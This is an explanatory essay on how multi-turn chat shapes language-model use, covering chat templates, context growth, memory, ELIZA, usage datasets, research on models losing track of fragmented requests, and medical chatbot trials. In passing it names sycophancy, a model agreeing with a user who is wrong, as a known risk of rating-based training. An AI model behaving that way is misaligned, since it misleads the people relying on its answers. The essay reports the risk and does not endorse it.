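# How multi-turn chat changes the way people use language models, and what that means for safety

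## From completing a text to holding a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes a text and predicts how it continues. Most people now use one through multi-turn chat, in which a person and the model alternate messages and the model writes each reply from the conversation so far. This format became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Before that, users, many of them programmers, typed a passage and got back a continuation. The newer format affects what people ask for, how much they believe the answers and how long they stay. It also gives the companies behind these products new problems to guard against, such as users who grow dependent on a chatbot or who spread a dangerous request over many harmless-looking messages.

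A turn is one message from one party, and an exchange is one user message together with the model's reply. Some researchers call an exchange a turn, so a "ten-turn conversation" may contain ten messages or twenty.

### What the model receives

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A base model, which has been trained on a large body of text and not trained further, only continues text in this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a person uses a base model by giving it a sequence to continue.

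A chat product still works by completing a text, but the text is laid out like the script of a play. Code called the chat template joins the messages into one long sequence, with markers that show where each message starts and whose it is. The traditional labels are system (for the developer's instructions), user and assistant. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) adds a fourth for the output of tools the model has called. The template printed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires user and assistant messages to alternate, and it ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, and the continuation is the reply.

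Developers have some choice over which speaker label a piece of text gets. PLaMo 2's developers considered treating a task's instructions as system text but decided to treat them as the user's words, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation in which the "user" label covers tool results and other outside input, so text under that label need not come from the user. The chatbot in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) receives documents from a knowledge base and demographic details about the user in the system message. The user ordinarily sees none of this. Providers may also place their own instructions above the developer's and keep them hidden.

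So the context, meaning all the text the model receives when it writes a reply, is larger than the conversation on the screen. It also grows in a lopsided way. Nothing in the model itself changes between one message and the next; the product supplies the earlier conversation again for every reply. If the hidden instructions take $s$ tokens, each user message $u$ and each reply $r$, the context for the $k$-th reply holds

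$$s + ku + (k-1)r$$

tokens. Take 1,000 tokens of instructions, 50-token questions and 500-token answers, which are made-up but plausible numbers. The first reply rests on 1,050 tokens. The tenth rests on 6,000, and 4,500 of those are the model's own earlier answers. The user's words make up about a twelfth.

Every model has a context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the product has to drop or shorten some of the text, and the user may not notice what was lost.

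### One trip, planned twice

If someone planning a trip in May types "Plan me a five-day trip to Lisbon" into a base model, the model may well continue with another travel request. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that base models "basically do autocomplete" and could respond to a question with more questions. To get an itinerary, the user writes the beginning of a document that would naturally contain one. It might have a title, a line about two vegetarians with 900 euros to spend, a finished plan for Porto as a pattern, and then "Day 1:". The model fills in any missing details based on what usually appears in such documents.

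If day three comes out badly, the user edits the text and runs it again. A completion interface carries nothing over to the next use, so next week the user has to enter the budget and diet again. A mistake, such as a Monday visit to a museum that is closed on Mondays, likewise persists only if the user leaves it in the text or pastes it back in.

In a chat interface, a user can get a trip plan by simply asking for one, though the first version may not suit them. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed as a limitation that its models "usually guess what the user intended" when a clarifying question would be better. The user then adjusts the plan through short follow-ups such as "We're vegetarian," "Make the third day slower," and "What would that cost?" These messages would mean little alone, but the model can interpret them because the product sends it the earlier conversation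 with each one.

Each new message is sent to the model with the earlier conversation, including the first reply's mistaken suggestion to visit a closed museum. When the user asks for ticket prices or an hour-by-hour schedule, the model works from a plan that still includes that visit. If the user notices the problem and objects, the objection joins the context, but the original suggestion stays there too. The model may well follow the correction, but it has to reconcile two conflicting statements, whereas someone editing the text in a completion interface would have deleted the wrong one.

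Starting a new chat used to clear all this away, but it may not when a product has memory, meaning that it stores information about a user and supplies it to the model in later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* reports that from April 2025 ChatGPT drew on all of a user's past conversations, in addition to the "saved memories" it already kept. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

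Suppose that during the Lisbon chat the user mentions a father with a bad knee, and the product mistakenly saves a note that the user has trouble with stairs. Six months later, the user asks for mountain walks and gets flat ones. Deleting the Lisbon chat may not help, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that saved memories are stored separately from the chat history and that a memory can remain after its chat is deleted. To remove the information, the user has to delete the memory, the chat, and any copy in uploaded files or connected apps such as Gmail. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" reduces later references but leaves the source in place. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. This kind of error is harder to find than the Monday museum, which the user can see on the page.

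### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People were talking to computers long before this machinery existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that conversed through a typewriter connected to a shared computer. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one, and recombined the pieces with a stock phrase (Weizenbaum, 1966). It could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. It chose between keywords by rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so the program could print a question about whom in particular the user had in mind.

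ELIZA could return to earlier remarks in a rudimentary way. When "my" was the leading keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworded copy, which it could print later if an input contained no keyword. In the sample conversation in Weizenbaum's paper, a woman says in her third message that her boyfriend made her come there. Twelve messages later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The question looks like insight, but the program had only retrieved the stored copy from a list.

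Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, which preserves their sense of being understood. Some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and hence perhaps of judgment that deserves belief.

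According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum later recalled that when his secretary first tried ELIZA, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He grew more worried, and in 1976 he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was appalled when others, including the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, saw ELIZA as the start of computerised therapy.

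This is thin evidence about users, since it consists of recollections and one remark about unnamed subjects, with no counts. To get better evidence, Weizenbaum proposed degrading the program step by step to find the point at which people stop believing in it. He also asked how much depends on what they hear beforehand about their partner. This fits Shrager's argument in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. The evidence about the program itself is stronger. *ELIZA Reanimated*, a 2025 account of running the recovered code on its original operating system, reports that the restored program reproduced the published 1966 dialogue except in two places.

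The large language models that arrived half a century later started out completing text rather than holding conversations. When OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it offered a "text in, text out" interface, in which the model produced text meant to match the pattern of its input. OpenAI (2020) wrote that users could "program" the model by showing it a few examples. By March 2021 developers had built more than 300 applications on it, and OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) already listed conversation among their uses. A text-completion interface can support a dialogue if someone types the speakers' names into the text.

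Developers next trained models to follow instructions, so that a plain question would get an answer. Chat models developed over the same period. Google had built the conversational models Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman remembered as good at playing a persona but less useful for practical work. He came to chat through WebGPT, a system that answered questions using web pages. He told Patel that question answering "really wants to be in a chat" because people ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask one back.

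Schulman also gave a second reason. The people OpenAI paid to write and rate model answers were confused by the task of completing a text "in a nice or helpful way", but they had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave. The conversational format therefore changed the training as well as the interface, and Schulman credits it with giving the model a more coherent personality. Part of the character that users see in a chatbot comes from how those workers imagined a helpful robot.

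The training began with conversations in which the workers wrote both sides, the user's and the assistant's. OpenAI mixed these with the data from InstructGPT, its instruction-following model, converted into dialogue. Workers then ranked alternative versions of a single message picked at random from a conversation, and further training made the model more likely to write the kind of message they preferred. The ratings therefore applied to one message at a time, though people would use the product for long conversations. A reader's approval is also an imperfect guide to a message's quality, and one known risk is sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user who is wrong.

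OpenAI's launch post compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT on one prompt, about Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then played along. This is a single example that OpenAI chose itself, but it is useful because each model answered only one question, so accumulated conversation cannot explain the difference.

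Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from the chat version. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the company had already finished training GPT-4, a far stronger model, and that 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested the chat version liked it, "but no one really raved about it". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, remembers slightly more foresight. He wrote in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025) that OpenAI had noticed developers enjoying conversations with the model in its test page for programmers, and had built a demonstration around that under the working title "Chat With GPT-3.5". The scale of the response still surprised him too.

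Schulman says ChatGPT succeeded because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, made things up slightly less often, and spread as people showed each other what it could do. It was also free. With so many differences at once, we can't tell from ChatGPT's popularity how much the conversation format contributed.

### Five things that go by one name

The same difficulty runs through most of the research. "Multi-turn chat" bundles at least five features, and each can occur without the others.

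- Alternating messages: the person writes, the model writes, the person writes again. ELIZA had this in full.
- Retained context, so that what came earlier shapes the next reply. ELIZA had almost none, only its short list of stored phrases. A person who keeps adding to one document in a text box has plenty, with no conversation at all.
- A human-like manner, such as saying "I", apologising or expressing sympathy. It comes from training and instructions, and a developer can make the same model brisk and impersonal by rewriting the hidden system message.
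- Memory across conversations. This can alter the very first reply in a new chat, when there is no earlier message for the model to draw on.
- Sheer length. A 200-page report pasted into one message makes a very long context with a single turn. Someone who sends two lines every evening for a year has a long relationship with the product and a short context each night. (Microsoft's 2023 limit on Bing conversations was a limit on length in messages.)

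An experiment that varies one of these reveals little about the rest. Researchers who show people the same paragraph either as a web page or as a chatbot's reply learn something about presentation, but not about what happens after fifty messages, since no participant has sent even a second one. Other researchers might give a model a task all at once or spread over ten messages, which tests how the model handles context but involves no human reader. Records of real conversations are in some ways the hardest to interpret, because people who write a hundred messages differ from people who leave after three, and by the hundredth message the context has grown as well. Even a new chat may draw on earlier ones if the participant's account has memory switched on.

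Weizenbaum reported that ELIZA, his 1966 program, gave some people a strong sense of being understood within minutes, even though it retained almost nothing. If he was right, alternating messages and a therapist's manner were enough to create that illusion. We can't tell from ELIZA whether memory and longer conversations would deepen it, but they aren't necessary for it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that they can depend on the model or its answer, while reliance is what they do with the answer, however they feel about it.

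Two friends on a day trip from Lisbon to Sintra ask a chatbot when the last train back leaves. The reply gives a time an hour too late. Ana thinks it is probably right but checks the station timetable anyway, and catches the train. She trusted the answer but did not rely on it. Ben has doubts, but his phone is nearly flat and dinner is going well, so he plans his evening around the answer and misses the train. He relied on it despite having little trust in it. This was also overreliance, which means accepting or acting on a wrong answer.

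Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the accuracy of the answers, and one evening cannot show whether Ana's does. We would have to follow her over many questions to see whether she is more confident in the chatbot on topics where it is usually right, perhaps the sights in Sintra, than on topics where it is often wrong, as it might be on train times. Ana would rank above Ben if we measured trust in the chatbot with a questionnaire, but below him if we measured it by what they did that night.

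## How people build up a request over several turns

Ana and Ben asked one question about a train and got one answer. Most conversations in two widely used public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are just as short. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two turns in both, counting each message as a turn. The median in the paper's own collection was eight turns, or four exchanges.

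Much of that gap comes from how each group found its conversations. Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with a chatbot, privately noting why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The tutorial used a trip as its example and told participants they should end up with a complete itinerary. The software also rejected people who finished unusually fast. This setup filters out quick questions, such as a request for a synonym, and the longest conversations, such as a chat that someone returns to every evening for a month.

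By contrast, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that a large fraction of the entries in WildChat were hardly conversations. WildChat's creators collected the entries by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to people who agreed to share their conversations. The same template appeared repeatedly with different text in it, for jobs such as translation or picking names out of a passage. A script that sends each job as a new chat would produce thousands of two-message records.

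Hicke and Tomlinson mainly studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their daily random samples from April to September 2024 contain 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, a mean of about 4.6 messages per conversation. But a few very long conversations can pull a mean well above the median, so we can't tell from the mean whether the typical Copilot user sent one message or two.

They also followed 11,905 individual Copilot users over the same six months to see whether people change as they gain experience. Across the whole population, the number of user messages per conversation and the length of users' sentences both rose by about half, because newcomers arrived with different habits. A given person's sentences grew only 6 to 10% longer, and moderately active users sent slightly fewer messages per conversation at the end than at the start. Heavy users likewise differed from light users from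 their first conversations onward.

WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's heavy users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations and programming 14.5%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for the equivalent Copilot group. Developers and researchers who treat WildChat as a sample of ordinary chat are therefore basing their picture of it on enthusiasts. The Copilot data also has limits, since it covers one product in 2024, and averages can hide people whose use changed in opposite directions.

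### Engagement or trouble

In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, 57.0% of user messages extended, deepened or built on the earlier task. Another 25.2% were opening requests, 12.5% were new requests later in the conversation, and only 2.9% retried an earlier request. Among follow-ups alone, about three in four extended the task and one in 26 retried it. People seem to have been getting what they wanted and then asking for more.

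Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, that extended interaction is a sign of difficulty rather than of productive use. They gave students a browser extension for submitting ChatGPT conversations, each with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 25 students submitted 194 usable conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that the goal had not been met. Of the conversations with a follow-up, 30.0% failed, compared with 12.0% of those that ended after one exchange. Failed conversations contained an average of 6.11 user messages, and successful ones 3.12.

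That conclusion is stronger than 194 conversations can support. The 12.0% figure is based on about nine failures. The students also chose which conversations to submit, following instructions to pick ones worth reflecting on. The type of task matters too. Coding had both the highest rate of follow-ups (80.0%) and, among the larger categories, the highest failure rate (32.0%), because people try again when a program doesn't run. Planning and advice had nearly as many follow-ups (69.2%), but only 11.5% of those conversations failed. Follow-ups are a normal part of adjusting a travel plan, for example. Where length and failure do go together, the failure may well have come first, since a useless first answer gives the user a reason to write again.

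Still, the low retry rate in the other study is weak evidence that participants were satisfied, because they reported more dissatisfaction in private notes than in their messages. Across the dataset, Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances in the notes and 450 in the messages. Simple approval made up 72.2% of participants' private reactions to replies, and nearly all the rest included some dissatisfaction, for instance that the content missed the point or the answer covered too much. Yet participants mostly went on extending the task whatever they thought of the last reply. In one example, an inexperienced traveller asks for help preparing for a trip and gets a standard checklist. The traveller complains in the note that it is generic and ignores the conference they are travelling for, but their next message just asks for a structured breakdown. Anyone reading the log would think the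 user was happy and wanted more detail. Some of the extra complaints may exist only because the instructions invited participants to say where and why they were dissatisfied.

So the two studies are compatible. People rarely ask for the same thing again, but many of the messages that look like progress are repairs. A company that measures engagement by messages per conversation will count repairs along with progress. Ratings don't fully separate the two either. One of the students sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that the answers had been wrong about 10% of the time.

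### Leaving things unsaid

Some of this repair work may be needed because the first message leaves out details. Chat lets people add the budget, the diet and the dates later, so they have less reason to include them at the start. Chat also resembles a conversation between people, who say only as much as they think the listener needs, a habit that linguists call the principle of least effort. A friend who hears "help me get ready for my trip" may already know that the trip is for a conference, and would ask if not.

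A model has only the context to work from, and it doesn't have to ask for what is missing. It can guess instead, and the guess then stays in the context, as the closed museum did in the Lisbon plan. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, includes an example in which a user writes only "I feel dizzy". The sample reply offers self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions all at once. The situation calls only for a targeted question, which doesn't appear until the end of the reply, where a dizzy person may never reach it.

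There is decent evidence that opening messages leave a lot out and that models can't reliably fill it in. Jin and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how fully each message conveyed the user's stated reason for sending it, and the average was 3.22. They then asked three strong models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) to infer the reason from the conversation. The guesses averaged 2.93 for similarity to what the user had written, just short of "partial overlap".

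There is less evidence that chat is the cause. None of these researchers compared what the same people typed first in a text box and in a chat window, and people were typing terse queries into search engines long before ChatGPT. It is plausible that chat leads people to say less, but the research so far mostly measures what happens after they have done so.

### Giving a model the request in pieces

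*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolates that second step by cutting test problems that state everything at once into fragments, called shards. One is a school maths problem about a boy named Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the fragmented version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Separate messages then give the rate, the target and the melting. A model given the rate and the target but not yet the melting may well answer three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when the last fragment arrives.

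A second, cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had access to all the fragments, chose whichever fitted the conversation best and revealed at most one per message. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 problems of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, school maths, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

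Every model did worse on every kind of task when the request came in pieces. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to each model's score with the full request. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that write out long reasoning before answering, fared no better than the others.

The researchers split the drop into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores, from 0 to 100, that a model gets over its ten runs at one problem, and $P_q(S)$ is the $q$-th percentile of those scores, then

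$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When requests were split across several turns, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, with about 50 points between the best and worst runs at the same problem. Laban and colleagues take this to mean that the models mostly keep their ability but become erratic.

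Part of that contrast comes from the way percentiles work. On four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 100 or 0. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If splitting the request across turns cuts its successes to three in ten, its best runs are still perfect, so aptitude stays at 100 and unreliability rises to 100. On those tasks, a fall in the success rate shows up almost entirely as unreliability. It's still useful to know that the model could have solved the problem, because that makes a second try worthwhile.

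Lowering the randomness of the model's word choices does not fix this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it got the whole request at once, but stayed at about 30 when the request came in fragments. A slightly different word in an early reply changes the next reply, and the differences accumulate.

The experiment's controls help show where the loss comes from. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks for the two models that Laban and colleagues tested in all five conditions.

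| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the fragments, as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fragment per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One fragment per message, each message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One fragment per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second row shows that cutting up the request did not lose or garble information, since the same fragments in one message did almost as well as the original. In the last row, the final message contains everything the model had in the second row, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower. The only difference is the earlier conversation, so having it in the context must cause some of the drop.

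Splitting a request over several messages does not in itself make the answer worse. When the researchers had the same two models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, quality did not drop. The models could add each new pair of sentences to the end of the translation. But in tasks like the snowball problem, where a later detail such as the melting changes the whole answer, splitting the request into just two messages was enough to make the models do worse.

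Laban and colleagues used the transcripts to identify four behaviors behind the failures. Models offered a complete answer too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They built on their earlier wrong attempts, which made their answers bloated. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. They also wrote long responses, which introduced more assumptions that they could later confuse with the user's requirements.

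I would not expect ordinary chats to fail at the 39% rate, because the simulation has biases in both directions. The researchers think it understates the problem, since the simulated user always supplies everything in the end and never gives up or wanders off. The scoring is also generous, because the conversation ends as soon as any attempt is right, which gives the model several tries. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points to a bias in the opposite direction, which is that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. A real person who reads "three hours" might reply that the model has forgotten the melting. The figure is best read as a measure of how models handle scattered information.

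The practical advice for users is to start a new chat and put everything into one message, perhaps after asking the model to consolidate what they have told it so far. Few people seem to do this unprompted. Jin and colleagues gave each participant two tasks and a "New Chat" button. Participants produced 2,155 conversations for 2,116 tasks, so hardly anyone started over. However, they had less reason to, because they had ten minutes and the answers were mostly satisfactory.

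### Editing the model's earlier replies

If the earlier conversation does some of the harm, the model's own replies may be part of the cause. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They ran five models through the fragmented problems, then replayed the same user messages with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had each model write a new final answer.

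This raised the mean score only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, which is about a seventh of the average gap between whole and fragmented requests. But the effect varied widely. On tasks graded pass or fail, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. It raised scores by 22 points on commands to other software and lowered them by 13 on programming, probably because an earlier draft of a program is useful when the next requirement arrives. Always deleting the model's earlier replies would remove useful drafts as well as bad guesses.

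Li and colleagues then tried to identify which replies had made the outcome worse. In a procedure they call Turn Surgery, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, and had the model answer the remaining user messages afresh. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations where fragmenting the request had clearly hurt the outcome. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the outcome. Among those scored as right or wrong, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned failure into success. But the typical reply did no harm. On average, 57.6% of the edits in a conversation changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% made things worse. The last reply before the final answer was not especially likely to be the one that caused the problem.

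The 48.4% figure likely overstates the share of failures that a single bad reply caused. The researchers chose conversations that had failed and tried about six edits on each, so some would have succeeded simply because the model got another try. To check this, they took 40 conversations with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, and compared each edited replay with a replay that kept the original reply. Editing still did better, by about 8 points on average, so extra tries don't explain the whole effect. Of the 219 edits in that check, 57 beat the unedited replay and 35 did worse. The method also keeps the user's messages fixed, whereas a real user might have responded differently to a different reply.

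The same study gives a rough idea of how newer models do. When requests were split into fragments instead of given whole, GPT-4o's score fell by 19.3 points on a 100-point scale, Grok 4.5's by 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 13.7. The scores of the other two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, fell slightly more than GPT-4o's. These are absolute differences, so they can't be compared with the 39%, which is relative. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but less than one might expect from their improvement at other things. Grok 4.5 scored highest of the five on whole requests but still lost more points than Luna. Stronger models have come out since, and the gap may be smaller for them.

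Training aimed directly at the problem seems to work better than general progress. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models on the answers they give when they have the whole request, while also teaching them to wait for the whole request before answering. It concludes that this largely closes the gap caused by incomplete requests for the five models tested. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that rewriting the user's input before the model answers recovers a substantial part of the lost performance. But both papers rely on the same simulated users, so we don't yet know how much either method would help a person who can't say clearly what they want.

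### Losing the diagnosis along the way

Researchers have studied that person most closely in medicine. In a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* cites, 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Models do very well on written medical cases, but the writer of each case has already decided which symptoms matter and put them into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap".

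In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people assess medical scenarios with and without a language model's help. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

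When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models did so less often: GPT-4o in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants named at least one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

The first loss resembles the fragment experiments, with real people instead of a simulated user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In two cases, though, a model started out right and then added wrong suggestions as more details came in. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar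 messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss is larger, at roughly 34 points compared with 26 for the first, and it happened after the model had already suggested a correct condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they picked from the suggestions only slightly better than chance. They also listed fewer conditions, 1.33 on average. Since one correct condition was enough to score, a shorter list gave them fewer chances, which accounts for some of the drop.

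Participants with a chatbot chose a level of care about as well as those without one, but they were worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a chatbot. This shows that the models' knowledge was not reaching the people who needed it. The two groups were also reading different material, so the comparison can't establish whether conversation is a worse format than a web page.

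The researchers collected these answers between August and October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. I found no newer trial that repeats the whole process, but one large study bears on its first step. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (*SymptomAI*, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses, using either standard medical questions or questions the chatbot chose itself. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version, judged against the diagnoses that participants later reported from their own clinicians. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and the chatbot's own.

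This is the best evidence so far that letting users decide what to mention lowers accuracy, since all five versions ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. However, that model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old, a diagnosis counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the top five, and the study did not test what users understood or did afterwards. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, but the Oxford figures show a bigger loss after the model replied, which better questions would not fix.

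Newer products still have this problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health that found it underrated more than half of true emergencies, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. When the description included friends or family playing down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Real users make such remarks without knowing how they affect the advice.

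### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues also ran the study with simulated patients. They told a language model to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult the same three models and answer the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, compared with less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% for the real participants.

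The test with simulated patients was too easy, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. People were no more likely to do well at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did well, and for level of care the relationship was weak. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, while the human participants varied.

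Bean and colleagues did not test why, but a comparison outside medicine suggests an answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service-style tasks, using the same chatbot. The simulated users gave more information up front, varied less, and pushed back less often when something went wrong. A simulated patient like these would avoid most of the first loss in the Oxford trial, because it has the scenario in its context and reports it in an orderly way. It would probably avoid much of the second loss too. The simulated patients were told not to use medical knowledge, but a language model is still good at spotting which condition in a list fits.

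*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real people. This criticism applies less to the fragment experiments, because Laban and colleagues used the simulated user only to deliver information at a controlled pace and drew their conclusions about the models. A developer can't use a simulation to find out whether patients will end up with the right understanding, because the patients' own misunderstandings are part of what needs testing.

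## Whether a conversational format makes claims more believable

People in the Oxford medical trial often settled on a chatbot's wrong suggestions. Wrong suggestions may be more convincing in a conversation. To test that, researchers would have to present the same claims, some of them false, on a page and in a chat, and ask people how much they believe them.

The case for expecting a difference has four steps.

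1. Alternating messages with a system makes it seem like a social partner.
2. People find claims more credible when they come from a social partner.
3. This extra credibility doesn't depend on whether the claims are accurate.
4. Trust in a chatbot is therefore less well calibrated than trust in a page with the same content.

Psychologists use the term social presence for the sense of dealing with an intelligent being. This sense could make claims more believable because people in conversation usually assume that the other person is trying to tell the truth. The philosopher Paul Grice counted this assumption among the rules that make conversation work. Checking every remark would make ordinary conversation impractical. ELIZA's users extended the same trust to its questions.

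The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. Suppose people rate true claims at 3.2 out of 5 and false ones at 2.2 on a page, and a chat adds 0.4 to both. They now believe more falsehoods, but they tell true from false as well as before. If $T$ and $F$ are the average ratings of true and false claims on the page, and the chat adds $g_T$ and $g_F$, the gap between them in the chat is

$$(T - F) + (g_T - g_F).$$

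Researchers call the gap between people's belief in true claims and their belief in false ones discernment. A conversational format shrinks this gap only if it makes false claims gain more belief than true ones. An equal gain might help people who are too suspicious of everything. But false claims could plausibly gain more, because if a chat makes people read less critically, they miss mistakes when the text is inaccurate and lose nothing when it is accurate.

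### One text in several frames

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave people short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones the human body has or what to do on meeting a wolf. Each participant received the answers in one of three forms, all with the same wording. They either read them on an online encyclopedia page, watched a video of a chatbot typing them out, or heard a voice assistant read them aloud. Half the answers were accurate, and the researchers planted mistakes in the rest. A reader could catch some of these mistakes without knowing the subject. For example, the faulty wolf answer recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed.

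Across two experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants were worse at telling accurate answers from faulty ones when they heard them from a voice agent than when they read them on an encyclopedia page. That may only be because listeners can't go back and reread. With a text chatbot, discernment did not differ significantly from the encyclopedia page in the first experiment but was lower in the second. The abstract reports that people detected errors better in static text than with either agent, but for the chatbot only the second experiment supports this.

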